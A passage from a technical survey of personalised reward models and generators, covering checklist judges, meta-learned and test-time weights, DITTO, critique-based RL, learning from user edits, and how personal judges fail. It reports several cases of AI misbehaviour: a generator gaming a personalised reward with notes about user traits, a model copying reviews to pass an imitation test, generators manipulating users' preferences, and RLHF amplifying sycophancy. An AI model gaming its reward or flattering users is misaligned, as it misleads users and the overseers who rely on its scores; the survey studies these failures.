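where s is the score on a criterion and w reflects whether the checklist marks it as essential, important or optional.

P-Check learns which criteria matter by comparing the chosen answer with the rejected one and with answers written for users with very different tastes. It divides the other answers' average total by the chosen answer's total, then recalculates this ratio without one criterion. If the ratio rises, the criterion was helping to tell the answers apart. Suppose the chosen answer scores 9 for separating fact from opinion and 8 for politeness, while the others average 3 and 8. The ratio is 11/17, or 0.65. Without the first criterion, it rises to 8/8, or 1, so the criterion matters. Without politeness, it falls to 3/9, or 0.33, so politeness gets no weight.

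On PRISM, P-Check raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 52.8% to 65.1%. On two datasets it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 61.6% for Chatbot Arena and from 55.5% to 75.5% for the BESPOKE benchmark. Without the procedure for weighting criteria, accuracy on PRISM fell to 60.0%. Seo and Lee acknowledge that some tastes, such as those in tone or pacing, are hard to write down as rules. A mistake in the checklist also directly affects the score.

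*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model that, for each question, infers a persona suited to the situation, writes a weighted rubric and scores the answers. The model learns first from examples and then through GRPO, with a reward for predicting the user's choice and a smaller one for covering preferences the user has stated or another model has inferred. A final stage adds increasingly difficult pairs.

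Because the model samples its text, it writes a somewhat different rubric each time. Zhang and colleagues use this to reduce noise by averaging:

score = average over m rubrics for this user + average over n rubrics for similar users.

On Chatbot Arena, one rubric gave 72.7% accuracy, and 16 of the user's own rubrics plus 8 from similar users gave 75.9%. Most of the improvement came from the user's own rubrics, since 32 of those alone gave 75.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Relying on 8 similar users alone gave only 66.9%. When the judge combined the user's own rubrics with those of 16 similar users instead of 8, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 72.6%. The similar users' average always counts as much as the user's own, so a larger group doesn't gain influence, but it probably includes people whose tastes are less similar.

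### Weights that change for each user

The last approach trains some of the judge's weights on the user's choices. Ordinary fine-tuning can do this, but it tends to overfit when there are only a handful of choices.

Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *One Adapts to Any*, reduces the risk by learning a good place to start. It uses a weighted sum of shared components, usually just two, and gives every user the same initial weights w₀. For one past choice, a step of size α changes the weights to

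w₀ + α(1 − P)(φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)),

where P is the probability the judge gave to that choice before the step. Take the answers that scored 3 and 1 and 1 and 3, with initial weights of 0.5 each. The judge is undecided, so P is 0.5. If the user chooses A and α is 0.2, the weights become 0.7 and 0.3, and the judge now favors A by 0.8. If the user chooses B, the weights become 0.3 and 0.7, and it favors B by the same amount.

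Training repeats this for many users. Each time, it adapts the judge to a tenth of a user's choices, tests it on the rest, and adjusts w₀ and the components so that the next adaptation will predict better. Users whose choices the judge predicts badly count for more. On PRISM, removing the learned starting point lowered accuracy from about 65% to 63%. For the tenth of users with the lowest accuracy, even the full method reached only 37.9%. Some of this must be chance, because each person has only about three test conversations and the researchers selected the worst tenth after seeing the results.

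Wang and colleagues' method, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), changes weights inside the language model without an ordinary training run. In every sixth layer it adapts one matrix, W, to the user. Let k be the vector that W receives once the model has read a prompt and a complete answer. This vector represents the answer. For each past choice, P-TTT makes the update

new W = old W + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ.

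Here η is the step size, and v is a direction derived from the weights that turn the model's output into a score. The ᵀ means that v and the difference multiply to form a matrix. In a single layer, the effect on the gap between two new answers is

change in gap = c × Σ (k_chosen − k_rejected) · (k_A − k_B).

The sum runs over the past choices, the dot multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the user. If c is positive and A differs from B in the same way that the user's chosen answers differed from the rejected ones, the gap shifts towards A.

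In this formula, swapping the labels reverses the adjustment because it turns k_chosen − k_rejected into k_rejected − k_chosen, which is the same vector with the opposite sign. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too. For example, suppose a past choice has k_chosen = (1, 0) and k_rejected = (0, 1), and the new answers differ by (0.6, −0.6). The dot product of the two differences is 1.2, so with c = 0.5 the gap shifts by 0.6 towards A. After a swap it shifts by 0.6 towards B.

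The final prediction doesn't always reverse, because the judge may already favor one response before the adjustment. Suppose the adjustment shifts the gap by 0.6 toward A with the original labels and by 0.6 toward B with swapped ones. If the unadjusted gap favored A by 0.2, it becomes 0.8 or −0.4, and the prediction changes. If it favored A by 1, it becomes 1.6 or 0.4, and the judge picks A either way. The proof also covers only one layer. In the reversal test, P-TTT changed 77.81% of its initially correct predictions on average.

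The table gives the accuracy in percent of the smaller judges that Wang and colleagues tested, each with four past choices per user.

| Judge | UF-P-2 (2 user types) | UF-P-4 (4 user types) | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

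Across both model sizes, P-TTT beat the best alternative by 3.9 points on average and 5.9 at most. It was also at least 1.7 times as fast as putting the choices in the prompt, because the judge doesn't have to process them again. Its accuracy depends on the type of update, and dropped to 50.1% on UF-P-2 when Wang and colleagues used an update designed for predicting text instead.

The two best-performing methods update weights using the difference between chosen and rejected answers, so they can't ignore the labels, whereas a judge given the labels in its prompt can. But all the users in this comparison were simulated. UF-P-2 is also an easy case of personalisation because the same two types of user appear in training and testing, so the judge only has to identify the user's type.

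### How much these methods gain with real people

With real people, a personal judge is usually only slightly better than a good shared one. Each row of the table compares the accuracy of a personal judge on PRISM with that of a shared reward model from the same study. Rows can't be compared with each other because the studies selected different pairs and used different models.

| Method | Shared judge, % | Personal judge, % |
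|---|---|---|
| SynthesizeMe persona with a fine-tuned reward model | 64.3 | 63.1 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| VRF | 60.1 | 61.8 |
| P-GenRM, one rubric | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, 24 rubrics | 63.3 | 68.1 |

Meta Reward Modeling reached 65.3% when it started from a newer pretrained reward model. Cai and colleagues tested other personal judges on PRISM, including VPL and LoRe, and none did better overall than the shared judge. Ryan and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned shared reward model beat all the existing personal ones they tried. Any gains they saw from SynthesizeMe over that shared model were small and within the margin of error, and they recommend it mainly for judges that work from a prompt, where its benefit was clearer.

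P-GenRM's larger gain may not be due entirely to personalisation. It reasons before it scores and goes through several stages of training, so it may be a better judge in general than the reward model in the comparison.

The small gains could mean that people largely agree, or that a few choices aren't enough to show how they differ. Accuracy on ordinary choices can't separate these explanations, because a shared judge already gets many of the pairs right.

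### A test built from personal differences

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to construct pairs of answers that differ only in how well they suit one person. They started from 2,830 questions by different users, each with the user's earlier posts and a list of what that user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer with instructions to cover the user's list and another with instructions to avoid it. The first counts as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one, which should therefore be a good answer for somebody else.

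Human annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. On the user's own criteria, the chosen answers averaged between 4.84 and 4.93 in the three subject areas, and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. Both sets were rated high for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but the chosen answers scored 0.4 to 0.7 points higher on helpfulness, so the pairs do not completely isolate personal preference.

The best result was 75.94%, which Gemini 3 Flash achieved on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The judges in this main comparison received no information about the user, so accuracy should have been near 50% if the pairs had differed only in personal fit. Ma and colleagues explain the higher figure by an overlap between personal and general criteria. For instance, one user with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would consider helpful. The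 difference in general quality probably contributed too. Style was also a partial clue, since simple classifiers using only features such as sentence length and common words could tell chosen from rejected answers 61% to 65% of the time. But the judges don't seem to have depended on wording, because paraphrasing all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

When Gemini 3 Flash received the user's list of criteria, its accuracy rose by more than 20 points, to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This agrees with Seo and Lee's finding that judges can apply personal criteria once they have them. The increase shows how much the test depends on knowing the user.

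Adding the raw profile, the ten most relevant earlier posts, made the judges less accurate than giving them no profile. Ordinary reward models are not trained to score answers with such material in the prompt, and the posts concern other questions. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate planner model to read the profile and the current question and write the criteria the user would probably apply. When these criteria replaced the profile, the judges recovered the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than they had been without a profile. However, training the planner required thousands of examples with known criteria, which few developers will have.

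Reward models designed for personalisation did poorly, and many ordinary reward models did better. With an 8-billion-parameter model, VPL scored between 58.3% and 67.3% depending on the subject, SynthesizeMe between 58.3% and 62.4%, and PAL, which mixes a few typical users' preferences, between 48.8% and 51.5%.

But the comparison puts these methods at a disadvantage. The benchmark has one question per user and none of the past choices these methods normally learn from, so Ma and colleagues had to adapt them. For example, they replaced PAL's individual weights for each user with a network that predicts weights from recent posts. They also trained the judges on Chatbot Arena, which has different users and questions. The scores above come from versions without a written summary of the user, and adding one improved 12 of 15 results by up to 7.4 points. Surprisingly, an ordinary reward model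 with 3 billion parameters scored 69% to 71%, about ten points more than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart after the same kind of training. The low scores are therefore better evidence of poor transfer to a new kind of user context than of failure when a user has supplied several choices.

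## Training a generator for one user

A personal judge predicts which answer a user would choose. It can improve the answers the user gets by picking the best of several drafts, criticising a draft for the generator to revise, or supplying the reward for reinforcement learning. Picking and revising leave the generator's weights unchanged, so one generator can serve every user. The generator can also train directly on a small set of the user's own writing, used as reference answers.

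### Choosing and revising drafts

Suppose a judge correctly predicts a user's choice between two answers 65% of the time, which is about what the better methods achieved with real people. If the generator writes two drafts and the judge picks one, the user gets the draft they prefer 65% of the time instead of 50%. The gain may be smaller in practice, because two drafts by the same generator are often more alike than the answers in a test set.

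*Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (Maram, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) presents PerFine, a system that combines choosing with revising to write a review as a particular user would. An 8-billion-parameter generator reads up to four of the user's earlier reviews and up to four by people who reviewed the same items, then writes a first draft. A 14-billion-parameter critic reads the same material and comments on the draft's tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and topic, and the generator revises it. This continues for five rounds. In the default version, the critic also compares each revision with the previous draft and keeps the more suitable one.

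Another language model scored the results against the reviews that the users had really written.

| Method | Yelp | Goodreads | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.400 | 0.445 | 0.410 |
| Revision alone | 0.402 | 0.453 | 0.432 |
| Revision, keeping the better draft | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.465 |
| The same, with three revisions per round | 0.449 | 0.483 | 0.473 |

Keeping the better draft accounts for 60% to 95% of the default version's gain, depending on the dataset. The critic's selection of drafts seems to have helped more than its feedback, at least with a generator this small. A 32-billion-parameter critic raised the Yelp score from 0.441 to 0.470. The critics and the evaluator all came from the Qwen family and may share biases, but GPT-5 mini did about as well as the largest Qwen critic.

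Advice may work better when the critic first writes down what it is looking for. *Explicit Style Extraction for Personalized Long-Form Text Generation* (2026) has a model fill in a profile of 28 aspects of a user's style, with supporting quotations and a list of habits to avoid. The model then writes a draft from the user's texts and revises it twice against the profile. This method did better in 25 of 27 comparisons than a baseline that only put the user's texts in the prompt, with an average improvement of 10.2%. Writing from the profile alone, without the user's texts, was worse in all 27 comparisons. Larger gains were possible only when the reviser could read what the user had actually written for the same task, which no real system could do.

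### A personal verdict as the reward

Choosing and revising take extra computation for every answer. Reinforcement learning moves that computation into training, but during training the generator can also learn to exploit the judge's flaws. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen with an ordinary reward model. The generator learned to add a short note that mentioned the user's traits, which raised the reward much more than it improved the answer.

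Their remedy was a judge that writes a critique before it gives a score. The judge reads a question, a written profile of the user and an answer, suggests improvements, and then scores the answer from −5 to 5 for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness. The reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The generator revises its answer using the critique, and the judge scores the revision too. PPO, the older reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the generator on all the original answers and a random half of the revisions. Because the generator wrote the revisions with a critique in its prompt, the update weights each one by its current probability divided by its probability when the generator wrote it, and clips this ratio to keep training stable.

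The table gives the percentage of comparisons with GPT-4o that each generator won, corrected for length.

| Generator | Before training | SFT | DPO | PPO | Critique-Post-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 31.2 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 53.1 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 34.0 | 43.5 | 42.3 | 65.2 | 76.8 |

(The paper's own table prints 61.6 for PPO with the larger model, but the six scores behind that figure average 65.2, which is also the number in the text.)

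The method raised PPO's score by about 11 points, and the larger model beat GPT-4.1, which scored 62.5. But training the judge took about 22,000 examples, with critiques written by GPT-4o mini, and the users existed only as profiles. Three human experts agreed well with GPT-4.1's evaluations, which supports the scoring, but an expert can judge only whether an answer fits a profile. A real user may want things the profile doesn't mention.

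### The user's own work as the reference set

A user's emails or essays can serve as examples for the generator to match, as human-written abstracts do in RAL, but there may be only a few of them. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method designed for fewer than ten examples, called demonstrations.

DITTO first fine-tunes the generator briefly on the demonstrations. The generator then writes several drafts for each demonstration's prompt, and DITTO assumes the ranking

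demonstration > latest drafts > earlier drafts.

It turns this ranking into preference pairs, trains the generator on them with DPO, and samples new drafts. In each batch, 70% of the pairs match a demonstration with one of the latest drafts, 20% match a demonstration with an earlier draft, and 10% match a later draft with an earlier one. Seven demonstrations with ten drafts each give 70 pairs of a demonstration and a draft in one round and 280 after four rounds, but these pairs still contain only seven texts by the user.

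DPO needs no separate judge because it can read a reward off the generator's probabilities. Rearranging the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty gives

reward = β × log(current probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers to the same prompt. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made a demonstration four times as likely as it was at the start and a draft half as likely. The demonstration scores higher by 0.1 × log 8, or 0.21, so the implied probability that the user prefers it is only 55%. The loss is still high, and training continues to widen the gap between the two scores.

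DITTO resembles a co-trained discriminator in that its labels record only who wrote each text, its drafts keep coming from the latest generator, and it uses the same loss as GAD's discriminator. But a discriminator can score one new draft above another, which lets GRPO reinforce the better one. DITTO ranks the demonstration above every draft and later drafts above earlier ones, regardless of quality. Shaikh and colleagues prove that the generator can still surpass the demonstrations if they fall far enough short of the best possible answers and training gets close enough to that best.

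The researchers tested DITTO with a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 authors, using seven texts by each. GPT-4 decided which of two generated texts was closer to a real text by the author being imitated. In a second test, 16 people each wrote or edited four emails, then compared emails generated for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows each method's win rate against the others, in percent.

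| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles | 16 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the participant refined | not tested | not tested | 46.9 |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| SFT on the demonstrations | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

All of DITTO's leads are statistically significant except its lead over GPT-4 with demonstrations on emails and blogs. Many of the participants were PhD students used to writing prompts, but the prompts they wrote worked less well than the four emails they provided, apparently because people find it easier to show what they want than to describe it.

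In a separate test on emails and blogs, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when all the drafts came from the start of training instead of being regenerated during training. SODA, which imitates a stronger model, did well with drafts recorded once, so new drafts may matter more when references are scarce. Resetting the starting model in every round lowered DITTO's win rate to 45.8%, and training for more than six rounds also worsened results, probably because the generator overfitted.

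Another way to get more training data from a small collection is to pair each text with a version that lacks the user's style. *Small Is Enough* (2026) has several language models paraphrase every paragraph a user has written, then trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, to turn each paraphrase back into the original. A hundred paragraphs and three paraphrasing models give 300 training pairs. Both texts in a pair have the same content, so the adapter mainly learns the user's wording. A discriminator could also be trained on these pairs, which would make it less able to rely on differences in topic.

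### Judges of style

A judge can also learn to compare styles in general and then receive one person's writing as user context. Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained such a judge on about 100,000 pairs of passages by 489 authors. Passages from two books by the same author got a label of 1, and passages by different authors got 0. For labels in between, another model rewrote a share of the sentences in each passage. If r₁ and r₂ are the two shares, the label is

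((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))², rounded to the nearest tenth.

Rewriting 30% of one passage and 20% of the other gives 0.76, which rounds to 0.8. The graded labels are meant to make the reward rise gradually as an imitation improves, instead of jumping from 0 to 1.

Liu and colleagues then used the judge, with its weights fixed, as the main reward for training an 8-billion-parameter generator with GRPO. The generator wrote stories in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy, with one novel by each as the reference. The stories' average style score was 0.893, higher than those of other open models, but it came from the reward pipeline used to train the generator. A generator can raise a fixed judge's score just by exploiting the judge's flaws, so the result needs to be confirmed by readers or a separate judge.

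Such a judge might miss differences between an imitation and the user's own writing, which Gupta and Ishihara (2026) measured with an authorship model in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* They gave six models available in January 2026 three reviews by each of 100 Amazon customers, and asked for a new review on a different topic in the same style. The authorship model measured the distance between the new review and the customer's own. An imitation succeeded if that distance fell below the threshold that best separated same-author pairs from different-author pairs. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never did.

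Gemini had mostly copied the customers' reviews. With the simpler of two prompts, its reviews contained 743 sentences taken word for word from theirs, while the customers' reviews shared only 58 sentences with one another. Elsewhere, Gemini changed only a few words, for example replacing "fitbit" with "the developers" in a complaint about a missing feature. A prompt telling it not to copy made little difference.

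A generator trained on a similar judge could also learn to score well by copying, so a reward for style needs a separate check for copying. The low scores of the other models are evidence only about prompting, since Gupta and Ishihara didn't fine-tune any of them. They also chose customers whose writing was unusually consistent. Most of the models imitated the more consistent writers in that group better, so people whose style varies may be even harder to imitate.

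### What an edit teaches

People often correct a writing assistant's drafts, and their corrections give a developer training data at no extra effort. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit can serve as three kinds of feedback. The edited text is a demonstration, and it is also the winner in a preference pair with the original draft. The amount of editing is a penalty, which a learned judge can predict and reinforcement learning can minimise. Replacing ten words of a 40-word email, for example, gives a penalty of 10/40, or 0.25.

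The theory explains when each use works best. It assumes that users tend to edit towards better answers. For example, if an ideal generator would write answer B four times as often as answer A, a user is four times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A. It also assumes that a user given any draft has a probability of at least γ of turning it into the best answer in one edit.

Under these assumptions, one edit multiplies the distance between the drafts' distribution and the ideal one by at most 1 − γ. At most 20% of the distance remains for a thorough editor with a γ of 0.8, but up to 90% may remain for someone who makes only small corrections, with a γ of 0.1. SFT imitates the edited texts, so it keeps any faults the user left in them, however many edits it trains on. DPO learns the direction of the change and can go beyond the edited text, but only if the pairs cover the kinds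 of answers the trained generator will write. Learning the cost works best when a simple function can predict it and the drafts already include some good answers.

Misra and colleagues tested this with a language model playing a user who had a hidden list of preferences, such as brief bullet points or a question-and-answer format, that depended on the kind of source text. A "strong" user applied the whole list in every edit, and a "weak" user applied a random part of it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter generator on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then had it write 200 new drafts for a strong user. The table gives the average edit cost (lower is better), which can exceed 1 because the user may change or add more words than the draft contained.

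| Method | Summaries, strong editor | Summaries, weak editor | Emails, strong editor | Emails, weak editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained generators | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT did much worse on summaries when the training edits came from a weak editor. DPO did better than SFT with weak editors, but on summaries with a strong editor it was worse than no training. Training on the sum of the two losses gave the best summaries. The last method keeps all three trained generators and learns from the user's edits which to use. It favors the generator whose outputs the user has edited least on average so far, with an allowance for those it has rarely tried.

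The combined methods were at or near the best result in every column, which makes them safer when a developer doesn't know how thoroughly a user edits. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning on the predicted cost, which is the way of using edits that most resembles a personal judge. The experiments also relied on the assumption that an unedited draft is good, but a real user may leave a draft unedited just because they are in a hurry.

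### How much data one person can supply

Co-trained systems have used far more references than most people could provide.

| Training data | Amount |
|---|---|
| GAD: prompts answered by a stronger model | 200,000 |
| VARL: human corrections to programs | 22,000 |
| RAL: grant abstracts | about 20,000 |
| Edits by one simulated user | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Choices by one user of a personal judge | often 5 to 15 |
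| Texts by one user of DITTO | 4 to 7 |

Someone who edited 20 drafts every working day would need two to four years to match the simulated user. The gap is just as wide within a single training step. *Right in the Right Way* reports that VARL's discriminator trains on batches of 1,024 texts, of which 512 are human references. If a user had supplied seven texts, each would appear about 73 times in every batch. The discriminator would probably memorise them and give any other text a low score, whether it was good or bad, which would leave GRPO with only noise to learn from.

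Training one generator on many users can reduce the data each user has to supply. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) treats each user as a separate small learning problem. It puts a few of a user's choices in the prompt of a 3-billion-parameter generator and uses a loss similar to DPO's to train the generator to favor the answer that user would choose for a new question. After training on many users, the generator can adapt to a new user from a few choices without changing its weights.

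The training users were synthetic, and Singh and colleagues generated more than a million choices for them. To vary the answers, they had a model list different viewpoints on each question and then write an answer from each. To keep each user consistent, they had a model add details to the user's description whenever it did not settle a choice. Without these details, a user whose description did not mention diet might choose vegan recipes in one question and a steakhouse in another.

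On synthetic users, the generator's answers beat those of the original model 82.6% of the time. The rate rose to 90.3% when the generator first wrote a description of the user, close to the 90.9% that the original model reached when given the true description. But training with the same loss, apparently without any user's choices in the prompt, reached 72.4%, so much of the improvement may not come from personalization.

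The same doubt applies to the test with 50 real people, who preferred the personalised answers to the original model's 68% of the time and to a fine-tuned model's 72% of the time. These results show that training on synthetic users can help real ones. Comparing each person's personalised answers with answers generated from another participant's choices would show how much of the benefit came from knowing the individual.

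A few choices can carry only a little information. Eight choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of user. Telling apart all 1,500 synthetic users in this test would take at least eleven choices. The generator has to learn everything else about people from the shared data.

A discriminator could share most of its training across users in the same way. *Efficient text generation of user-defined topic using generative adversarial networks* (2020) combines a large general discriminator with a small special one that is retrained whenever the user's requirements change. The small one has only two layers and five inputs, so it learns quickly. It judges topic rather than personal style, but the same split could work for style. A shared discriminator could learn from thousands of writers how real texts differ from imitations, and each user would need only a small adjustment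 or a few sample texts. Liu and colleagues' judge shows that at least the shared part is feasible.

### The full personal loop

An early experiment, *Personalized sentence generation using generative adversarial networks with author-specific word usage* (Yuan and Huang, 2019), trained a generator and a discriminator together for one writer. It used 1,013 articles by ten *Washington Post* reporters. A GAN trained only on the target reporter's articles scored 0.14 on BLEU-3, which measures how many short word sequences the generated sentences share with that reporter's real ones. Training on all ten reporters' articles about the chosen topic lowered the score to 0.09. When the generator and the discriminator also received the target's typical words and sentence patterns, the score rose to 0.20.

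This is weak evidence that shared training with a little personal information beats training on one person alone. The system also kept only words that were common among all the reporters or typical of the target, and replaced every other word with the most similar one that the target used often. This step could raise the score even if the discriminator had no effect. The models were very small by current standards.

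No published study appears to have co-trained a modern language model with a discriminator on one person's writing or choices. DITTO uses drafts that change during training but has no discriminator, Liu and colleagues' system has a style judge that is not trained on the generator's output, and Critique-Post-Edit relies on written profiles. An informative first experiment would compare such co-training with DITTO on the same few texts, using the users' own judgments as the gold standard.

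### A proposal for deeper personalisation

In *Guardian Angels* (2026), the essayist Gwern Branwen proposes a language model for each user that imitates that person's values, preferences and personality, and acts on the person's behalf. He gives several reasons for changing the weights instead of the prompt. Chatbots learn from the averaged preferences of many people, which makes their writing generic. A prompt can't hold a lifetime of text, and in his view it mostly draws out abilities the model already has, so it fails for people unlike those in the training data. A model with fixed weights also doesn't retain corrections. He speculates that a model with a settled identity would be harder to hijack with malicious instructions, because it would read them without obeying them.

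The model would keep training on everything the user writes, mixed with some older data to preserve its general skills. Several versions would run side by side, and when they disagreed, the model would ask the user and train on the answer. Well-chosen questions could teach it more than a large amount of ordinary text, which would ease the shortage of data. Branwen estimates that constant training would cost at least three times as much as ordinary use, and suggests designing for more than $1,000 a month. He would evaluate the model on that user alone, for instance by how well it predicts their new writing and how much they edit its drafts.

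DITTO's advantage over prompting supports the case for changing the model's weights, and the imitation failures that Gupta and Ishihara found are at least consistent with it. FSPO is evidence against it, since its generator adapts to new users through the prompt alone, though only after being trained to do so. Branwen's planned prototype would train on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages, so its success would be weak evidence that the approach works for people who have written far less. His essay presents a plan and no experimental results, and he has founded a startup to build such models.

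The plan also doesn't explain how imitation would produce the better-than-usual work Branwen wants. Training a model to predict a person's text teaches it to write as that person usually does, and a discriminator trained on the same text would penalise anything recognisably better. The user's answers and corrections would have to supply the higher standard.

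## How a judge fitted to one user goes wrong

A user's choices and corrections can improve the generator's output only if the judge learns the right lesson from them. The judge can fail to do so in four main ways.

| Failure | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to a few choices | All five answers a user chose happened to contain a list, so the judge rewards lists | Have the judge predict choices by the same user that it has not seen, and compare it with a shared judge |
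| Relying on topic or profile cues | The judge scores answers the same way for every nurse | Swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels, or compare two users with similar profiles and opposite choices |
| Rewarding agreement | A false answer scores higher because the user believes it | Keep the question and answers the same, change only the user's opinion, and see whether the correct answer loses points |
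| Changing the user | The generator persuades the user to want whatever earns it an easy reward | Give a random half of users a generator that was not trained on the judge, and compare how the two groups' choices change |

Testing a judge for overfitting takes more choices than most users supply. To tell a judge that is right 65% of the time from one that guesses, a developer needs about 85 choices the judge was not trained on. With only three per user, that judge would still get at least two wrong for 28% of users. Developers therefore pool their results over many users, which hides the users for whom the judge is least accurate.

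Pooled results suggest that overfitting is common. Cai and colleagues tested LoRe, which fits each user's weights separately. On PRISM, with about three conversations per user, LoRe scored 1.4 points below a shared judge. On Reddit summaries, with 50 to 150 choices per user, it scored 0.5 points above the shared judge, a difference within the variation between runs.

A profile is a reasonable guide when the judge knows nothing else about a user. The judge fails if it keeps following the profile after the user's choices contradict it. Small judges with past choices in their prompts did badly on the label-swapping test, so they may have this fault.

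The last two tests need interpretation. On matters of taste, the scores should change with the user's opinion, so the test for agreement needs questions with known answers. Changing a user isn't always harmful, since good teachers also change what their students prefer. A developer would have to check whether the users are better off, or at least whether they approve of the change when they learn how it happened.

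### Why few labels leave more room for gaming

A generator can raise its score by finding answers that the judge overrates, and a judge with little data makes larger errors. Suppose a user has no real preference between a plain answer and any of 100 variations on it. For each variation, the judge uses ten of the user's choices to estimate how often the user would pick it over the plain answer. By luck alone, the variation with the best record will usually have won eight or nine times out of ten, so the generator would adopt it with no benefit to the user. With 1,000 choices for each variation, the best record would be only about 54%.

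*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a judge that gives each of K answers a single score with one that learns every pair of answers separately. Learning pairs separately raises the upper limit on the judge's errors by a factor of about √K, because the judge no longer pools the K − 1 comparisons that involve each answer. With 16 answers, the limit is about four times as high. Pooling across users should help for the same reason, although the calculation is about pooling across answers.

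Most personal judges, however, pool data across users. Meta Reward Modeling usually fits just two weights to each person, so a few unrepresentative choices can't distort the judge much. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that shared judges are easier to game than personal ones, because averaging contradictory choices creates misleading patterns that a generator can exploit.

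Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of scarce data on shared judges and found that judges trained on more comparisons let a generator reach a higher true quality. The claim that scarce data has the same effect on personal judges still rests mostly on argument. Zhu and colleagues saw a generator game a personalised reward by adding a note about the user's traits, but they did not vary how much data about the user the judge was given. A direct test would fit judges to 5, 50 and 500 choices by the same simulated user, train a generator on each judge, and record when that user's true satisfaction peaks.

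### How training increases agreement

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and the starting model agrees with it in a share p of its answers. With the usual KL penalty, ideal training changes that share by

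p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z,

where m_agree is the average of e^(reward/β) over the answers that agree, m_correct is the same average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers.

If a model agrees 20% of the time at first, β is 0.05 and agreeing earns 0.1 more reward, training raises agreement to 65%. With the same β and reward, a model that agrees only 1% of the time at first would rise to 7%. Models that are confident about the facts are harder to corrupt because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

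Training against a judge that scores corrections higher on average can still make a model agree with the user more often. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 0.3, so agreeing answers average only 0.03. With weak training (β = 0.5), the share of answers that agree falls from 20% to 18%. With strong training (β = 0.05), it rises to 58%, because the few agreeing answers that score 0.3 become much more likely. Comparing average scores before training would not reveal this risk.

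A personal judge could make sycophancy worse, because the judge can infer the user's opinions from past conversations and reward agreement with them even when they appear nowhere in the prompt.

Whether judges learn to reward agreement depends first on whether people prefer agreeable answers. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that they do and that more data can't help, since a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the winner was better or merely more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker and less uniform effect. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset built to record diverse values in five countries.

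Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets differ in their users and questions as well as their instructions, so the cause isn't clear. Still, the contrast is evidence against the problem being inherent in pairwise choices. It is also a reason for caution about personal judges, several of which were tested on Chatbot Arena.

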